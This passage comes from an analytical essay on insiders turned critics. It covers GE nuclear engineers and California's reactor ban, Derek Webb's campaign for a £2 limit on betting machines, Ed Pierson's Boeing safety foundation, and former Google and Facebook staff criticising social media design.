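The Court cited Bridenbaugh's sworn statement in a footnote, along with a congressional report and other sources, to support the point that some reactors might have to close for lack of storage space. It was a single reference, but here his expertise bore directly on the economic argument that won.

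### The ban in 2026

The ban is still in force. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) wrote in a June analysis of a nuclear power bill that the state's energy commission has never found that an approved technology exists for disposing of high-level waste. The federal government was supposed to start taking used fuel from the plants by 1998, but it still has no permanent place to put it.

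The bill, AB 2647 by Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, would originally have exempted reactors with a federally licensed design from the ban. Sierra Club California, the Union of Concerned Scientists and other groups objected, as Davis Vanguard (2026) reported, and by May lawmakers had reduced the bill to a study. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. According to the text on GovBuddy's page for *AB 2647* (2026), the energy commission must report by 1 January 2028 on what new reactors could contribute. It must consider, among other matters, recommended revisions to state law, including the two sections that contain the ban.

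Political support for the ban has weakened. Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that state lawmakers now worry less about used fuel and more about reaching their goal of 100% clean electricity by 2045. California has one nuclear plant left, PG&E's Diablo Canyon, which the legislature has allowed to run until 2030.

It is harder to say how many reactors the law prevented. In the utilities' lawsuit, the trial court found that they would revive their plans for new plants if the ban and related provisions were struck down. That suggests the law had a real effect in the late 1970s, although the utilities had to show that it was harming them to sue. Today the effect may be small. Ralph Cavanagh of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, helped defend the ban as a lawyer in 1983. He now says that no California utility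 or independent power producer has had "the slightest interest" in building more reactors, because of the cost, according to Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026). His view deserves some weight because it makes the law he defended look less important.

### Expert work for paying clients

After the vote, the engineers needed to earn a living. Activists, legislators and foreign governments had begun calling Minor for advice on nuclear safety, and the three founded a consulting firm, MHB Technical Associates, named after their initials. Bridenbaugh said it advised state governments. In the 1990s, the authorities in Vienna hired Minor because they were worried about ageing Soviet-built reactors in countries that could not afford to maintain them.

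MHB is a doubtful example of a watchdog group, because it worked on the questions its clients paid it to answer. But the firm lasted much longer than the campaign, and Minor stayed until he retired in 1999. Its engineers could live on client fees instead of donations, which the Federation of American Scientists had struggled to survive on.

The work also let them take part in official proceedings as experts. In September 1981, for example, Bridenbaugh and Hubbard submitted a sworn statement to the NRC's appeal board on Diablo Canyon. Hubbard had prepared for it by reviewing PG&E's proposed low-power tests, using the company's licence application and safety analysis. An expert witness, unlike a campaigner giving a speech, can pick out a particular test in the operator's own documents and explain to a board what is wrong with it. This work also helped keep the engineers' knowledge current after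 they lost access to GE's records.

The engineers' paid work did not give them much power over the result at Diablo Canyon, where both reactors went into commercial service, in 1985 and 1986. It also made their motives easier to question, since they now earned money partly by criticising the industry.

Their best-known job was advising on *The China Syndrome* (1979), a thriller in which a television crew witnesses a near-meltdown. The actor and producer Michael Douglas hired Minor as technical adviser to make the accident and the control room realistic. In the film, a valve sticks open, and an operator misreads the amount of cooling water and makes things worse. An actor plays an engineer, credited as Greg Minor, who explains what went wrong.

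Twelve days after the film opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in an accident very similar to the one it depicted. The accident would have brought huge attention to reactor safety without the film, but thanks to Minor, millions of people already had a fairly accurate idea of what such an accident involved.

### The Mark I warning

Bridenbaugh's technical warning was about the Mark I, the containment that GE used on many of its early reactors. If a large pipe breaks, cooling water escapes and flashes into steam. Most reactors hold the pressure in a big, strong building. The Mark I is smaller and uses a pool of water to condense the steam before the pressure gets too high.

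In 1975 Bridenbaugh was reviewing whether the containment could survive dynamic loads, the sudden forces created as steam and air rush into the pool. The designers had not allowed for these forces. Bridenbaugh told ABC News in *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011) that they could "tear the containment apart" and cause an uncontrolled release.

He thought some of the plants should shut down until engineers finished the analysis. GE and the utilities refused, and he told Today in 2011 that this was why he left. Campaigners have since made his position sound stronger. In *Ex-GE Engineer Highlights Critical Fukushima Reactor Design Flaw* (2013), Greenpeace says he recommended shutting down every Mark I reactor for repairs.

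The industry fixed much of the problem. According to GE, the NRC issued an order on the Mark I in 1980, and the company passed it on to all its customers. Plants strengthened their steel structures and fitted quenchers, devices that spread the steam out as it enters the water. Bridenbaugh compared the work to reinforcing bridges against earthquakes.

It is unclear how much of this was due to his resignation. GE and the utilities were already analysing the problem while he worked there, and his disagreement with them was about whether the plants should keep running in the meantime. They would probably have made some changes without him. His resignation and testimony to Congress may have made the problem harder to put off, but four years passed before the order.

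Doubts about the design continued after the repairs. In 1986 Harold Denton, then the NRC's head of reactor regulation, told an industry conference that he didn't have "the same warm feeling about GE containment" as he had about larger types. He urged operators to consider seriously whether their plants could cope with a severe accident.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where five of the six reactors had Mark I containments. Three reactors melted down and their containments failed. Many reports treated this as proof that Bridenbaugh was right. Time's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* described the loss of power and the rising pressure as precisely the issue that made him resign.

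Bridenbaugh was more careful, saying that, as far as he knew, the plant's owners had corrected the flaws he identified, at considerable expense. He blamed the Fukushima disaster on the earthquake, the tsunami and the Mark I design, which he called "less forgiving" than some others. The danger he had found in 1975 was a violent shock soon after a pipe broke, whereas at Fukushima the pressure built up over hours because the plant had no power for cooling.

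So the accident bore out the broader worry that a Mark I gives operators less margin when cooling fails, though it did not test his specific finding. *Reactor Design in Japan Has Long Been Questioned* (Zeller, 2011) reported that experts had long considered the Mark I more likely to fail in an emergency than competing designs. Twenty-three reactors in the United States still used it.

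## A casino-game inventor and Britain's £2 limit on betting machines

Derek Webb had already made his fortune when he campaigned against high-stakes gambling machines in British betting shops, whereas the three General Electric engineers had to find paying clients after they resigned. Webb was a professional poker player from Derby who began selling casino table games in 1994. His best-known invention, Three Card Poker, is played in casinos around the world. He sold his games to a small American company in 2011, reportedly for £17 million, and retired.

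He and his partner, Hannah O'Donnell, then founded the Campaign for Fairer Gambling and paid for it themselves. In 2013 it launched Stop the FOBTs, which demanded that the government cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals (FOBTs) from £100 to £2. The government made this cut in April 2019.

### How the machines worked

A fixed-odds betting terminal (FOBT) is an electronic gambling machine in a betting shop, and customers used it mostly for roulette. They could stake up to £100 every 20 seconds, or £18,000 an hour, and campaigners often gave the hourly figure as the amount someone could lose.

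Nobody was likely to lose that much, because roulette pays out on some spins. On a wheel with a single zero, the house keeps an average of 2.7% of all stakes. Someone who staked £18,000 in an hour would lose about £490 on average, though an unlucky player could lose several thousand. With a £2 limit, the average loss from an hour at the same speed is about £10.

Other gambling machines on the high street already had a £2 limit. In *Government should be commended for making the right decision on FOBTs*, Matt Zarb-Cousin, the campaign's spokesman, explains how bookmakers avoided it. They introduced the betting machines in 2001 and argued that, because a server outside the shop decided each result, a spin was legally the same as a bet on a horse race. The Gambling Act 2005 allowed the machines but limited each shop to four, which gave bookmakers a reason to open several shops close together.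 By 2018 there were about 34,000 machines in just under 9,000 shops, and customers were losing £1.8 billion a year on them.

In 2007 or 2008 Webb found a copy of Three Card Poker on one of these machines. He writes in *The story of the man behind the Campaign for Fairer Gambling* that it ran several times faster than the casino version and paid back less, so gamblers lost money nearly ten times as fast. As a game designer, Webb could see this at once, but he knew much less about running a betting shop, so he hired Adrian Parkinson, who had managed one. Zarb-Cousin, his other employee, was a former gambling addict who also worked as a press officer for the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn.

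### The campaign, 2013 to 2019

Local councils were complaining about betting shops before Webb started, but mainly about how many there were. In 2012 a committee of MPs suggested letting councils allow more than four machines per shop, so that bookmakers would have less reason to open new shops. Stop the FOBTs turned attention to the maximum stake.

The campaign's first big story appeared in the Guardian in January 2013, under a headline about £5 billion gambled on Britain's poorest high streets. The figure came from the campaign's research on the 50 constituencies with the highest unemployment, and it counted money again each time a customer won it back and staked it. Customers lost about £1.5 billion on FOBTs in the whole country that year. Stephen Donoughue, a gambling industry consultant, is hostile to the campaign in his doctoral thesis, *Masked Morality* (2024), and says the story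 blatantly misled the public. He is right that most readers would have taken £5 billion as the amount people lost. The campaign got the attention it wanted, and several MPs repeated the figures.

That year Newham Council in east London refused to license another Paddy Power shop, arguing that it would make most of its money from machines and so would not really be a betting shop. The campaign paid for a survey of 501 residents to support the council's case. The council lost in court and then joined the call for a £2 limit. In November 2014 it sent the government a formal proposal, backed by 93 councils, but ministers rejected it the following July.

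Ministers had kept the £100 limit after a review in 2013, saying there was too little evidence on harm, but by the end of 2014 Labour and the Liberal Democrats both supported a £2 limit. As a compromise, from April 2015 the government required anyone staking more than £50 to use a loyalty card or pay at the counter. Over the next two quarters, the amount staked in bets above £50 fell by £6.2 billion from a year earlier, but the amount staked in bets between £40 and £50 rose by £5.1 billion. *FOBT £50 regulation analysis*, an academic study for the charity GambleAware, concluded that the change had not necessarily reduced harm.

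Both sides used this result. Campaigners could argue that only a much lower limit would work. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, worried that a very low limit would make customers play for longer or switch to other games.

Tracey Crouch, a Conservative MP who had criticised the machines in Parliament, became the gambling minister in May 2015. A year later MPs set up an all-party parliamentary group on FOBTs, an informal body with no legal powers, under the Labour MP Carolyn Harris. The group held hearings in the style of an official inquiry and recommended a maximum stake of £2 in January 2017. That October the government published four options for the maximum stake: £50, £30, £20 for roulette and £2 for slot games, or £2 for everything.

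In March 2018 the Commission advised a limit of £30 or less for roulette and £2 for slot games. It found no clear evidence that a lower stake alone would reduce harm, but thought there was enough to justify caution. In May the government chose a £2 limit for all games. It reasoned that many problem gamblers staked modest amounts, so only a very low limit would affect them. This was close to the campaign's argument. PoliticsHome's *£2 betting machine limit would put a stop to big losses* reports an analysis by Landman Economics, a consultancy the campaign had used before, which found that only a £2 limit would prevent losses of more than £100 a session.

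The government set no date for the change, and London Councils, which represents the capital's boroughs, expected the £100 limit to last until at least 2020. In the October 2018 Budget the chancellor, Philip Hammond, chose October 2019. Campaigners had hoped for April, and Crouch resigned in protest. Harris and the former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith then persuaded enough MPs, including Conservatives, to support an amendment to the Finance Bill that the government faced defeat. In mid-November it gave in and brought the date forward to April 2019.

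### What his own money allowed

The Sun reported that by the end of 2017 Webb had spent £3 million on the campaign and given more than £500,000 to Labour and the Liberal Democrats. The campaign cost him roughly £600,000 a year, which was a lot for a group with one demand, though far less than the industry's £1.8 billion.

The money paid for staff, a marketing agency, opinion polls and economic reports. In his *Written evidence (GAM0027)* to a House of Lords committee in 2019, Webb added that he had provided legal support for whistleblowers who had worked for the bookmaker Ladbrokes. He had also lent an analyst to the office of Tom Watson, Labour's deputy leader, to work on ideas for a new Gambling Act.

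Webb had never worked for a bookmaker, so he had no nondisclosure agreement with one and no job to lose. The Ladbrokes whistleblowers had inside information but needed help with the legal risk, and he could afford to provide it. He also had no donors who might lose interest during six years of reviews and consultations. Most watchdog groups, including the nonprofits that former AI lab staff have founded, depend on other people's money. A self-funded campaign, however, reflects one person's priorities, and its opponents can attack that person instead of the campaign's arguments.

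### Commercial motives and rival firms

The bookmakers said that Webb's old casino business would gain from a lower limit on bookmakers' machines. Webb replied that he had sold his games for payments that did not depend on how well the games did. He and O'Donnell each kept less than 5% of the shares in the company that bought the games, so they still had a small financial interest. He also pointed out that he could have charged for the use of his game. A fee of 5p a day on each of 20,000 machines would have brought him £1,000 a day.

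The bookmakers' trade association and its chief executive alleged that the casino industry funded Zarb-Cousin. They later withdrew the claim and agreed to pay his costs and libel damages, as he recounts in *A new context means a new approach to advance the debate*.

The Conservative MP Philip Davies made a different accusation, calling the campaign "a rich man's grudge match". The accusation has some basis, since Webb told the Guardian, in an interview archived by News Sniffer, that he had been annoyed to find his game on the machine, and that "rather than sue I backed a campaign to make my point". But a grudge does not make his case against the machines wrong, and it might explain why he kept going.

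The bookmakers' supporters had better grounds for criticising the parliamentary group. Webb's campaign and Bacta, the trade body for slot-machine operators, paid a lobbying firm to provide the group's administrative support. *The slippery slope gambling edition* (2019), a post on the blog Velvet Glove, Iron Fist, lists casinos, bingo clubs and arcade companies among the group's donors. These firms competed with betting shops for customers, and arcades were limited to a £2 stake while bookmakers could offer £100. Parliament's standards commissioner also upheld a complaint that the group had been slow to declare the lobbying firm's part in its report.

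Webb says he never took money from others but welcomed evidence from anyone. Bacta had commissioned a study of the machines' economics from the consultancy NERA, decided not to publish it, and gave it to him. The arrangement suited both sides and resembles what Kastner found in Brussels, where campaigners did best when part of the industry wanted the same rule. Rival firms' support makes the parliamentary group look less like an independent inquiry, though it does not show that the limit was a bad idea.

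Webb now campaigns against slot machines in arcades and bingo halls, and Coinslot, a trade paper aligned with Bacta, attacks him for it. If he had been working for the arcades, he probably would not have turned against them after winning the £2 limit.

### How much was Webb's doing

The industry's critics got the £2 limit they asked for, and that figure is the best evidence of the campaign's influence. The regulator had advised a limit of up to £30 for roulette, and senior bookmakers told the Financial Times that they expected about £20. Some cut was likely once Crouch became minister, because councils, churches and several newspapers all wanted one. Without Webb, it would probably have been smaller and might have come later. But £2 was already the limit on other high-street machines, so someone else could have proposed it.

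Webb's opponents also give him a great deal of credit. Donoughue thinks the campaign changed the political debate about all forms of gambling "for good". Testimony from opponents usually deserves extra weight, but the industry had a reason to exaggerate Webb's role, because attributing the law to a rich man's money rather than public demand makes it look worse.

Donoughue also blames the bookmakers. He ran a parliamentary group friendly to gambling from 2007 to 2023, and recalls people at its meetings urging the bookmakers' association to cut the maximum stake voluntarily. The association always refused, saying a lower limit would close shops and eliminate jobs. A cut to £20 in 2014 might have satisfied ministers.

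Public support for the exact figure was weaker than the campaign suggested. In the government's online survey, 69% wanted a lower limit and 69% of those chose £2, which is about 48% of everyone who answered the first question. The survey was open to anyone, so campaigners were probably overrepresented. Webb's political donations cannot easily explain the cut to £2, because a Conservative government made it and The Sun named only Labour and the Liberal Democrats as recipients.

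### Shops, losses and harm after the cut

The bookmakers' association had used a report by the accountancy firm KPMG to warn that the number of shops could fall to as few as 4,500. In a sponsored post on LabourList, the campaign compared this with the official count for the first year, in which the number fell from 8,320 to 7,681. It called this a 6% decline, but it is 7.7%.

The numbers have kept falling. The table combines the campaign's figures, the Gambling Commission's official counts, and the latest quarterly number, reported by Tupikova (2026) in *Gambling Commission*.

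| Period | Betting shops | Change since the year to March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2019 | 8,320 | – |
| Year to March 2020 | 7,681 | −7.7% |
| Year to March 2024 | 5,931 | −28.7% |
| Year to March 2025 | 5,825 | −30.0% |
| April to June 2026 | 5,510 | −33.8% |
| KPMG's lowest forecast | 4,500 | −45.9% |

Britain now has fewer betting shops than at any time since they became legal in 1961, according to Gaming Intelligence's *GI State of Play* (2026). There are still about 1,000 more than in KPMG's lowest forecast, but the campaign's early claim that the forecast was a fantasy looks weaker than it did in 2020. The stake limit must have hurt some shops, because it removed much of their income. But customers were already moving online before 2019, and the pandemic closed shops for months, so the later closures alone are weak evidence of the limit's effect. In PoliticsHome's *Bookies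 warnings to government exposed as false*, campaigners acknowledge that bookmakers employed 4,000 fewer people after the change, and partly blame a move to staffing shops with one person.

The limit clearly reduced losses on the machines. They fell 41% in the first year, from £1.826 billion to £1.075 billion. Losses at stakes above £2 fell by £1.142 billion, but losses at £2 or less rose by £390 million, replacing about a third of that drop. The campaign says that none of the remaining £751 million moved to other kinds of gambling, because online revenue kept growing at about its earlier rate. That is reasonable evidence against a large shift, but it cannot rule out a smaller one. Bookmakers still depend on the machines, which Webb himself says account for 80% of turnover in betting shops, compared with about 85% before the cut.

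Evidence that the limit reduced harm is weaker. The share of people in gambling treatment who mentioned betting-shop machines fell from 26.4% to 20.3% in the first year. This is encouraging, but the share could have fallen because other problems grew, and it covers only people who sought help. *Harmful impacts of gambling*, from the University of Birmingham, credits the limit with a "consequential reduction" in harm but gives only the fall in machine revenue as evidence.

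Surveys provide only weak evidence that the limit reduced harm. The share of adults with a gambling problem fell from about 0.6% in 2019 to 0.3% in 2020 and stayed there until 2022. But the pandemic began between the first two figures, when shops were shut and people's habits changed, and a pilot of a new survey method later produced a much higher rate. No study comparing similar gamblers with and without the limit supports the claim that it reduced harm. Still, people who lost £751 million less in a year were probably better off on the whole.

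### Labour donations and gambling taxes

By September 2019 Webb had put money into Gamban, software that blocks gambling websites, and he later funded a new group, Clean Up Gambling. *Turning the tables* (Davies, 2024) reported that he was backing a campaign to raise up to £3 billion a year from gambling duties. In November 2025 the Labour government raised the duty on online casino games from 21% to 40%. Webb was one of many people who wanted this, and the government also had its own reasons to do it because it was short of money.

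Webb gave money to both Labour and the Liberal Democrats before the 2024 election because he was disappointed with the Conservatives' plans for gambling reform and hoped the Liberal Democrats would take Conservative seats. In *I'm not a dodgy donor* (2026) he says he has not donated to Labour since. He also admits calling the gambling minister, Fiona Twycross, "useless" in a radio interview shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister. A spokesman for the gambling company Flutter presented this as a donor demanding a change of minister. Webb said he was in no position to demand anything. A former engineer who had not donated to Labour could have insulted Twycross without facing that accusation.

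Before the October 2026 Budget, 90 Labour MPs asked the chancellor to raise the duty on higher-stakes gambling machines (*90 Labour MPs Urge Chancellor To Lift Machine Games Duty*, 2026). Bookmakers and bingo companies objected. Burnham had announced that he would end the "aim to permit" rule, which makes it hard for councils to refuse a licence to a gambling venue.

Webb welcomed that plan in *A moral approach to gambling, not politics as usual* (2026) and described a loophole that few outsiders would notice. At most 20% of the machines in an arcade or bingo hall may be of the type with the highest jackpots. Tablet computers count as machines, so some venues keep unused ones in order to install more high-jackpot machines.

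## A former Boeing manager's foundation for aviation safety

Unlike Derek Webb, who never worked for a bookmaker, Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory he later criticised, Boeing's 737 plant in Renton, near Seattle. He now runs the Foundation for Aviation Safety, an American group that monitors Boeing's aircraft and the officials who regulate them. The foundation has had a lot of press coverage and has given evidence to the US Senate, but it is hard to find a rule or practice that changed because of its work.

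### Warnings before the 737 MAX crashes

Pierson commanded a squadron in the US Navy and later spent three years at the 737 factory. One of his teams planned how each plane would be built, and the other helped workers who were stuck and needed a part, a drawing or a quality check. In *A Boeing whistleblower speaks out*, a February 2024 WLRN interview, he describes how the work fell behind. The factory had three assembly lines, and every night each plane moved to the next position. When engines and then other parts began to arrive late, the planes kept moving and workers had to do jobs out of order. They worked long overtime and reported more and more defects.

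In June 2018 Pierson emailed the manager of the 737 programme and then met him, asking him to stop production until the workers had recovered. He wrote that the pressure could end up "embedding safety hazard(s) into our airplanes", as Schweller (2025) reports in *Boeing Whistleblower Continues to Advocate for Airline Safety*. Pierson retired that August, although he had hoped to stay another five to seven years.

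In October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia. The plane was a new 737 MAX, the latest version of the 737. Pierson then asked Boeing's lawyers, chief executive and board to shut the factory down. In March 2019 another MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people, and US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. In December 2019 Pierson told a House of Representatives committee that Boeing had ignored his warnings.

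Pierson put his concerns in writing before either crash, so he did not develop them with hindsight. General Electric, by contrast, could say that its three engineers had never raised a broad concern about nuclear power.

### The foundation's documents

Pierson campaigned on his own for several years before setting up the foundation around August 2023. He works with Joe Jacobsen, a former safety engineer at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft makers and airlines.

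Neither man now has access to Boeing's factories, so the foundation relies partly on public records. U.S. airlines must report malfunctions to the FAA, which keeps them in a public database that is awkward to search and requires users to know the technical names of an aircraft's parts. Pierson and Jacobsen found more than 1,200 reports that Alaska Airlines had filed on 53 new MAX planes over about two years. The reports covered engines, anti-icing systems, flight computers and autopilots. Pierson wrote to the airline's chief executive in April 2023, and the foundation published a report that September. He says the chief executive never replied and the airline's press office did not return his call.

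On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. Pierson had already warned the airline about poor work at the factory that built the plane, but his evidence was less specific to this accident than it seemed. Boeing delivered the plane on 31 October 2023, after the foundation's report came out, and the problems Pierson listed did not include loose or missing bolts. The 1,200 reports average about 23 per plane, which is hard to interpret without the same figure for other models. Pierson told WLRN that people would expect a brand-new plane to be perfect, but few planes can meet that standard.

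The foundation also uses records that are not public, and Boeing employees often contact Pierson with complaints. He told senators in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2024) that he had given records of the work on the Alaska plane to the FBI.

### What other investigators found at the factory

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reported a month after the blowout that bolts meant to hold the panel were missing after repairs at Renton. In June 2025 it concluded that Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision, and it criticised the FAA's oversight. These findings strongly support Pierson's main complaint that the factory could not be relied on to do its work properly.

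A panel of government and industry experts also supported part of his account. Congress ordered the study in 2020, and the panel reported to the FAA in February 2024. The Associated Press, in Fortune, says the experts found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over safety. Employees who checked the planes doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation, and constant changes to safety training and procedures confused people. The panel made 50 recommendations to Boeing and three to the FAA.

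The experts did not confirm everything Pierson said. Congress had not asked them to investigate particular accidents, so their report is evidence about Boeing's safety culture but not about the cause of the crashes. They also thought Boeing had reduced the risk of retaliation since the crashes, though not enough. Two months after the report, Pierson told senators that conditions had, "if anything", worsened. He had left the factory almost six years earlier and was relying on what employees told him. Employees who contact a well-known critic are likely to be the ones with the worst complaints.

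When Boeing said it had no record of who removed the door panel, Pierson called this a criminal cover-up and said that detailed records existed. The NTSB concluded that workers had never made the record that Boeing's procedures required. Pierson may well have had other records of the work on that plane, but they do not show that Boeing hid a record of the panel's removal.

### The theory of electrical defects

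Both MAX crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. On each flight, a single sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. Pierson accepts this but thinks defects from the factory also played a part. He points out that the planes were only two and four months old, and both had shown electrical and electronic faults within their first month of service.

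Pierson was right that American investigators had not looked into the factory. An NTSB official confirmed this by email to him and a victim's mother. Under international rules, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and the NTSB's role was to represent the United States and coordinate with Boeing and the FAA. According to Pierson, the NTSB saw no reason to investigate the factory because it thought it already knew why the sensors had failed. It blamed poor calibration in the first crash and a bird strike in the second.

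Pierson's theory has official support for only one of the two crashes, and investigators disagree about that one. Indonesia's investigators traced the false reading on the Lion Air flight to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly, which does not support his theory. In their final report on the second crash, published in December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators blamed electrical problems that dated from the plane's production. The NTSB rejected that finding as unsupported by the evidence and said that something, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor.

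There is better evidence that some MAX planes left the factory with electrical defects. According to Pierson's Senate statement, the FAA reported in March 2024 that chafed wiring had made MAX planes roll without a command from the pilots. That shows the defects were real, but not that they caused either crash. Boeing has redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, which should protect a plane from one false reading, whatever its cause.

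Pierson's time at Renton qualified him to describe late parts and tired workers, and other investigators later found similar problems. His explanation of why a sensor failed in Ethiopia falls outside that experience. It depends on fault records that any competent engineer could analyse, so his years at Boeing should not give it extra weight. Audiences may miss this distinction because a former Boeing manager sounds like an authority on anything Boeing builds.

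### The Air India crash

Pierson commented on a case further from his own experience after Air India Flight 171 crashed on 12 June 2025, shortly after leaving Ahmedabad for London, killing 260 people. The plane was a Boeing 787, a model Pierson had not worked on at Renton. Boeing built it at Everett, also in Washington state, and it reached India in 2014, before he worked at the 737 factory. He told the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, that the Everett factory "was known to be having a lot of manufacturing quality issues" at the time.

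India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) said in a preliminary report in July 2025 that the fuel switches for both engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff" about three seconds after take-off, and the engines lost thrust. The AAIB did not say how or why the switches moved. Many people suspected one of the pilots.

In October 2025 the Foundation for Aviation Safety published a statement calling the report "incomplete and misleading". It wanted the AAIB to release the full transcript of the cockpit recording, the fault messages the plane had sent automatically, and the warnings the pilots saw. It also wanted to reform the international rules, arguing that manufacturers should not help investigate accidents in which their own products may be at fault. That concern is reasonable, but the statement also referred to "electronic and systems failures that led to the tragedy", as though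 the cause were already known.

On 12 January 2026 the foundation gave the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations a history of the plane's faults, which *AI-171 Crash* (Chitra, 2026) describes. According to the history, the faults began on the day the plane arrived in India and included tripped circuit breakers, short circuits, smoke and overheating. In January 2022 a fire damaged a panel that distributes power from the left engine, and Air India had to replace the whole panel. The foundation sent photographs of the soot. Three months later confusing signals about the landing gear grounded the plane again, and engineers replaced several electronic units. The foundation suggested that the plane might have had hidden defects since it was built, and asked the FAA to investigate similar failures and inspect other 787s.

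The fire and the replaced parts are specific enough for investigators to check, but the foundation has not shown how any of them could have moved two fuel switches three years later. A long list of faults on an eleven-year-old plane is also hard to judge without knowing how many faults other 787s of that age have had.

The foundation then sent documents to the AAIB through a British investigator. The New Indian Express' *International aviation watchdog highly critical of AAIB* (2026) puts the number at about 100, while the foundation wrote "hundreds" in its own letter, according to Gajara's *US Aviation Safety Group Accuses AAIB Of Withholding Critical Data* (2026). On 26 August the head of the AAIB replied that the bureau had received the material on 10 June and its team was examining it. The next day Pierson accused the AAIB of an "egregious breach" of the international rules because neither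 of its reports had mentioned the documents.

The dates weaken that accusation. The AAIB published its preliminary report eleven months before the documents arrived, and its interim report only two days after they arrived. Pierson's better argument is that Air India and Boeing had the same records from the start, so the AAIB should have obtained them within days. But the rule he cited requires investigators to gather and analyse relevant information, and the AAIB said it was doing so.

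Pierson's theory has supporters with their own reasons to want it to be true. Prokerala's *AI-171 flight crash probe* (2026) reports that the Federation of Indian Pilots asked the AAIB to assess the foundation's material carefully, and an electrical cause would help to clear the crew. Beasley Allen, an American law firm that represents more than 140 of the victims' families, also cites the foundation's work on its page *Air India Flight 171*. The theory's popularity is poor evidence for it because of these interests, though they do not make it wrong.

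The government has so far found no evidence of a mechanical fault in the fuel switches. In July 2026 a minister told parliament that detailed tests of a 787 switch had found nothing abnormal, though engineers were still inspecting the larger unit that contains it (Mehta, 2026, *Air India AI-171 Crash*). A working switch does not rule out an electrical fault elsewhere in the plane.

On 18 November the government told India's Supreme Court that the Air India crash investigation was in its final stage and asked for two to three more weeks (Business Standard, *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt*, 2026). The captain's father has asked the court for a separate inquiry. The court will wait for the AAIB's final report before it decides (James, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*, 2026).

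### What the foundation has changed

The foundation has certainly reached the first of the four steps, attention, though much of that attention came because of accidents. Reporters called Pierson after the Alaska blowout because it had made Boeing's factory a national story. The foundation's own contribution is clearer in the Air India case, where newspapers in Britain and India relied on its submission to report the plane's fault history.

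The foundation also has some claim to the second step, a place on the agenda. In March 2024 Pierson and his colleagues met the head of the FAA and the deputy transport secretary, and gave them a list of 35 problems with a proposed solution for each. In April he testified to the Senate subcommittee. But the blowout had already put Boeing on the agenda, and the subcommittee also heard from Sam Salehpour, an engineer who still worked at the company. The January 2026 submission went on the Senate record, but no one is obliged to act on it.

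There is no good evidence that the foundation reached the third step, a changed rule. The FAA became stricter after the blowout. It increased its inspectors at the 737 factory from four or five to about 20, and its head, Michael Whitaker, told Congress that Boeing could not increase production until quality improved. These changes were close to what Pierson had been asking for. But he himself told senators that officials had ignored the factory's problems and admitted them only when the blowout forced them to, and that the NTSB was investigating the factory because of harsh media coverage. Pierson would have benefited from claiming the credit, so his explanation is probably right.

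Congress ordered the expert panel's study three years before the foundation existed, so the foundation did not bring it about either. Pierson's 2019 testimony may have helped persuade Congress to act, but after 346 deaths Congress would very likely have passed a law without him. The law it passed mainly changed how the FAA approves new designs, whereas Pierson had complained about how the factory built planes.

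Pierson says Boeing has restored many of the quality inspections it had removed, but no evidence links that decision to the foundation. As far as he knows, Alaska Airlines did not act on his letter. In August 2026 he was still complaining that nobody had warned the airlines that fly the 787.

Part of the reason may be that officials think they already have the expertise the foundation offers. Finance Watch succeeded with members of the European Parliament who lacked technical expertise and had asked for it, but the FAA and the NTSB employ their own engineers and can call on Boeing's. Pierson also told the two officials he met in March 2024 that their organisations were "lazy, complacent, and reactive", which was unlikely to make them want his help.

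The AAIB's review of the documents is the closest the foundation has come to affecting an investigation, but the investigators could have obtained the same records from Air India or Boeing.

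## Former Google and Facebook staff against social media harms

Former social media staff have used their inside knowledge in three ways, and the results are easier to compare because they were pressing the same few companies. Tristan Harris, a former Google designer, spread a message through the Center for Humane Technology. Jeff Allen and Sahar Massachi, both former Facebook employees, founded the Integrity Institute in 2021 to pool the knowledge of people who work on safety at many companies. Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, copied thousands of internal documents and released them.

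Haugen's documents did the most to change what the companies must do. But state attorneys general needed five years to win binding terms, and the nonprofit Haugen founded seems to have had little part in that effort.

### "Time well spent"

In 2013 Harris shared a long slide presentation with colleagues at Google, asking them to design less distracting products. It spread through the company, but he thought it changed little, and he left a few years later. He then made his case in public under the slogan "time well spent".

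Harris argued that the companies sell advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer, and their designers learn which features keep people there. He often compared a phone to a slot machine. Someone who refreshes a feed does not know whether anything interesting will appear, and he argued that this uncertainty makes people do it again. He wanted companies to judge a product by whether its users were glad afterwards that they had spent time on it.

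In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, borrowed the slogan to announce a change to the news feed. The feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and publishers, and would favour posts that started conversations. Harris and his colleagues launched the Center for Humane Technology the following month.

Mark Zuckerberg adopted a critic's slogan, but the effect on Facebook's conduct was mixed. In late 2017 the company had already begun to show fewer viral videos, which Zuckerberg said cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. The ranking change in January 2018 had a different effect because it used a points system. According to documents that Haugen later gave the Wall Street Journal, a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. Posts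 that made people angry drew a lot of comments, and Facebook's researchers warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage.

The documents also showed that comments and sharing had been falling during 2017, which worried Facebook. The company therefore had a commercial reason to change the feed, regardless of what Harris said. Unlike Finance Watch, which gave European lawmakers amendments they could copy into a bill, Harris gave Facebook a phrase that the company could decide how to measure.

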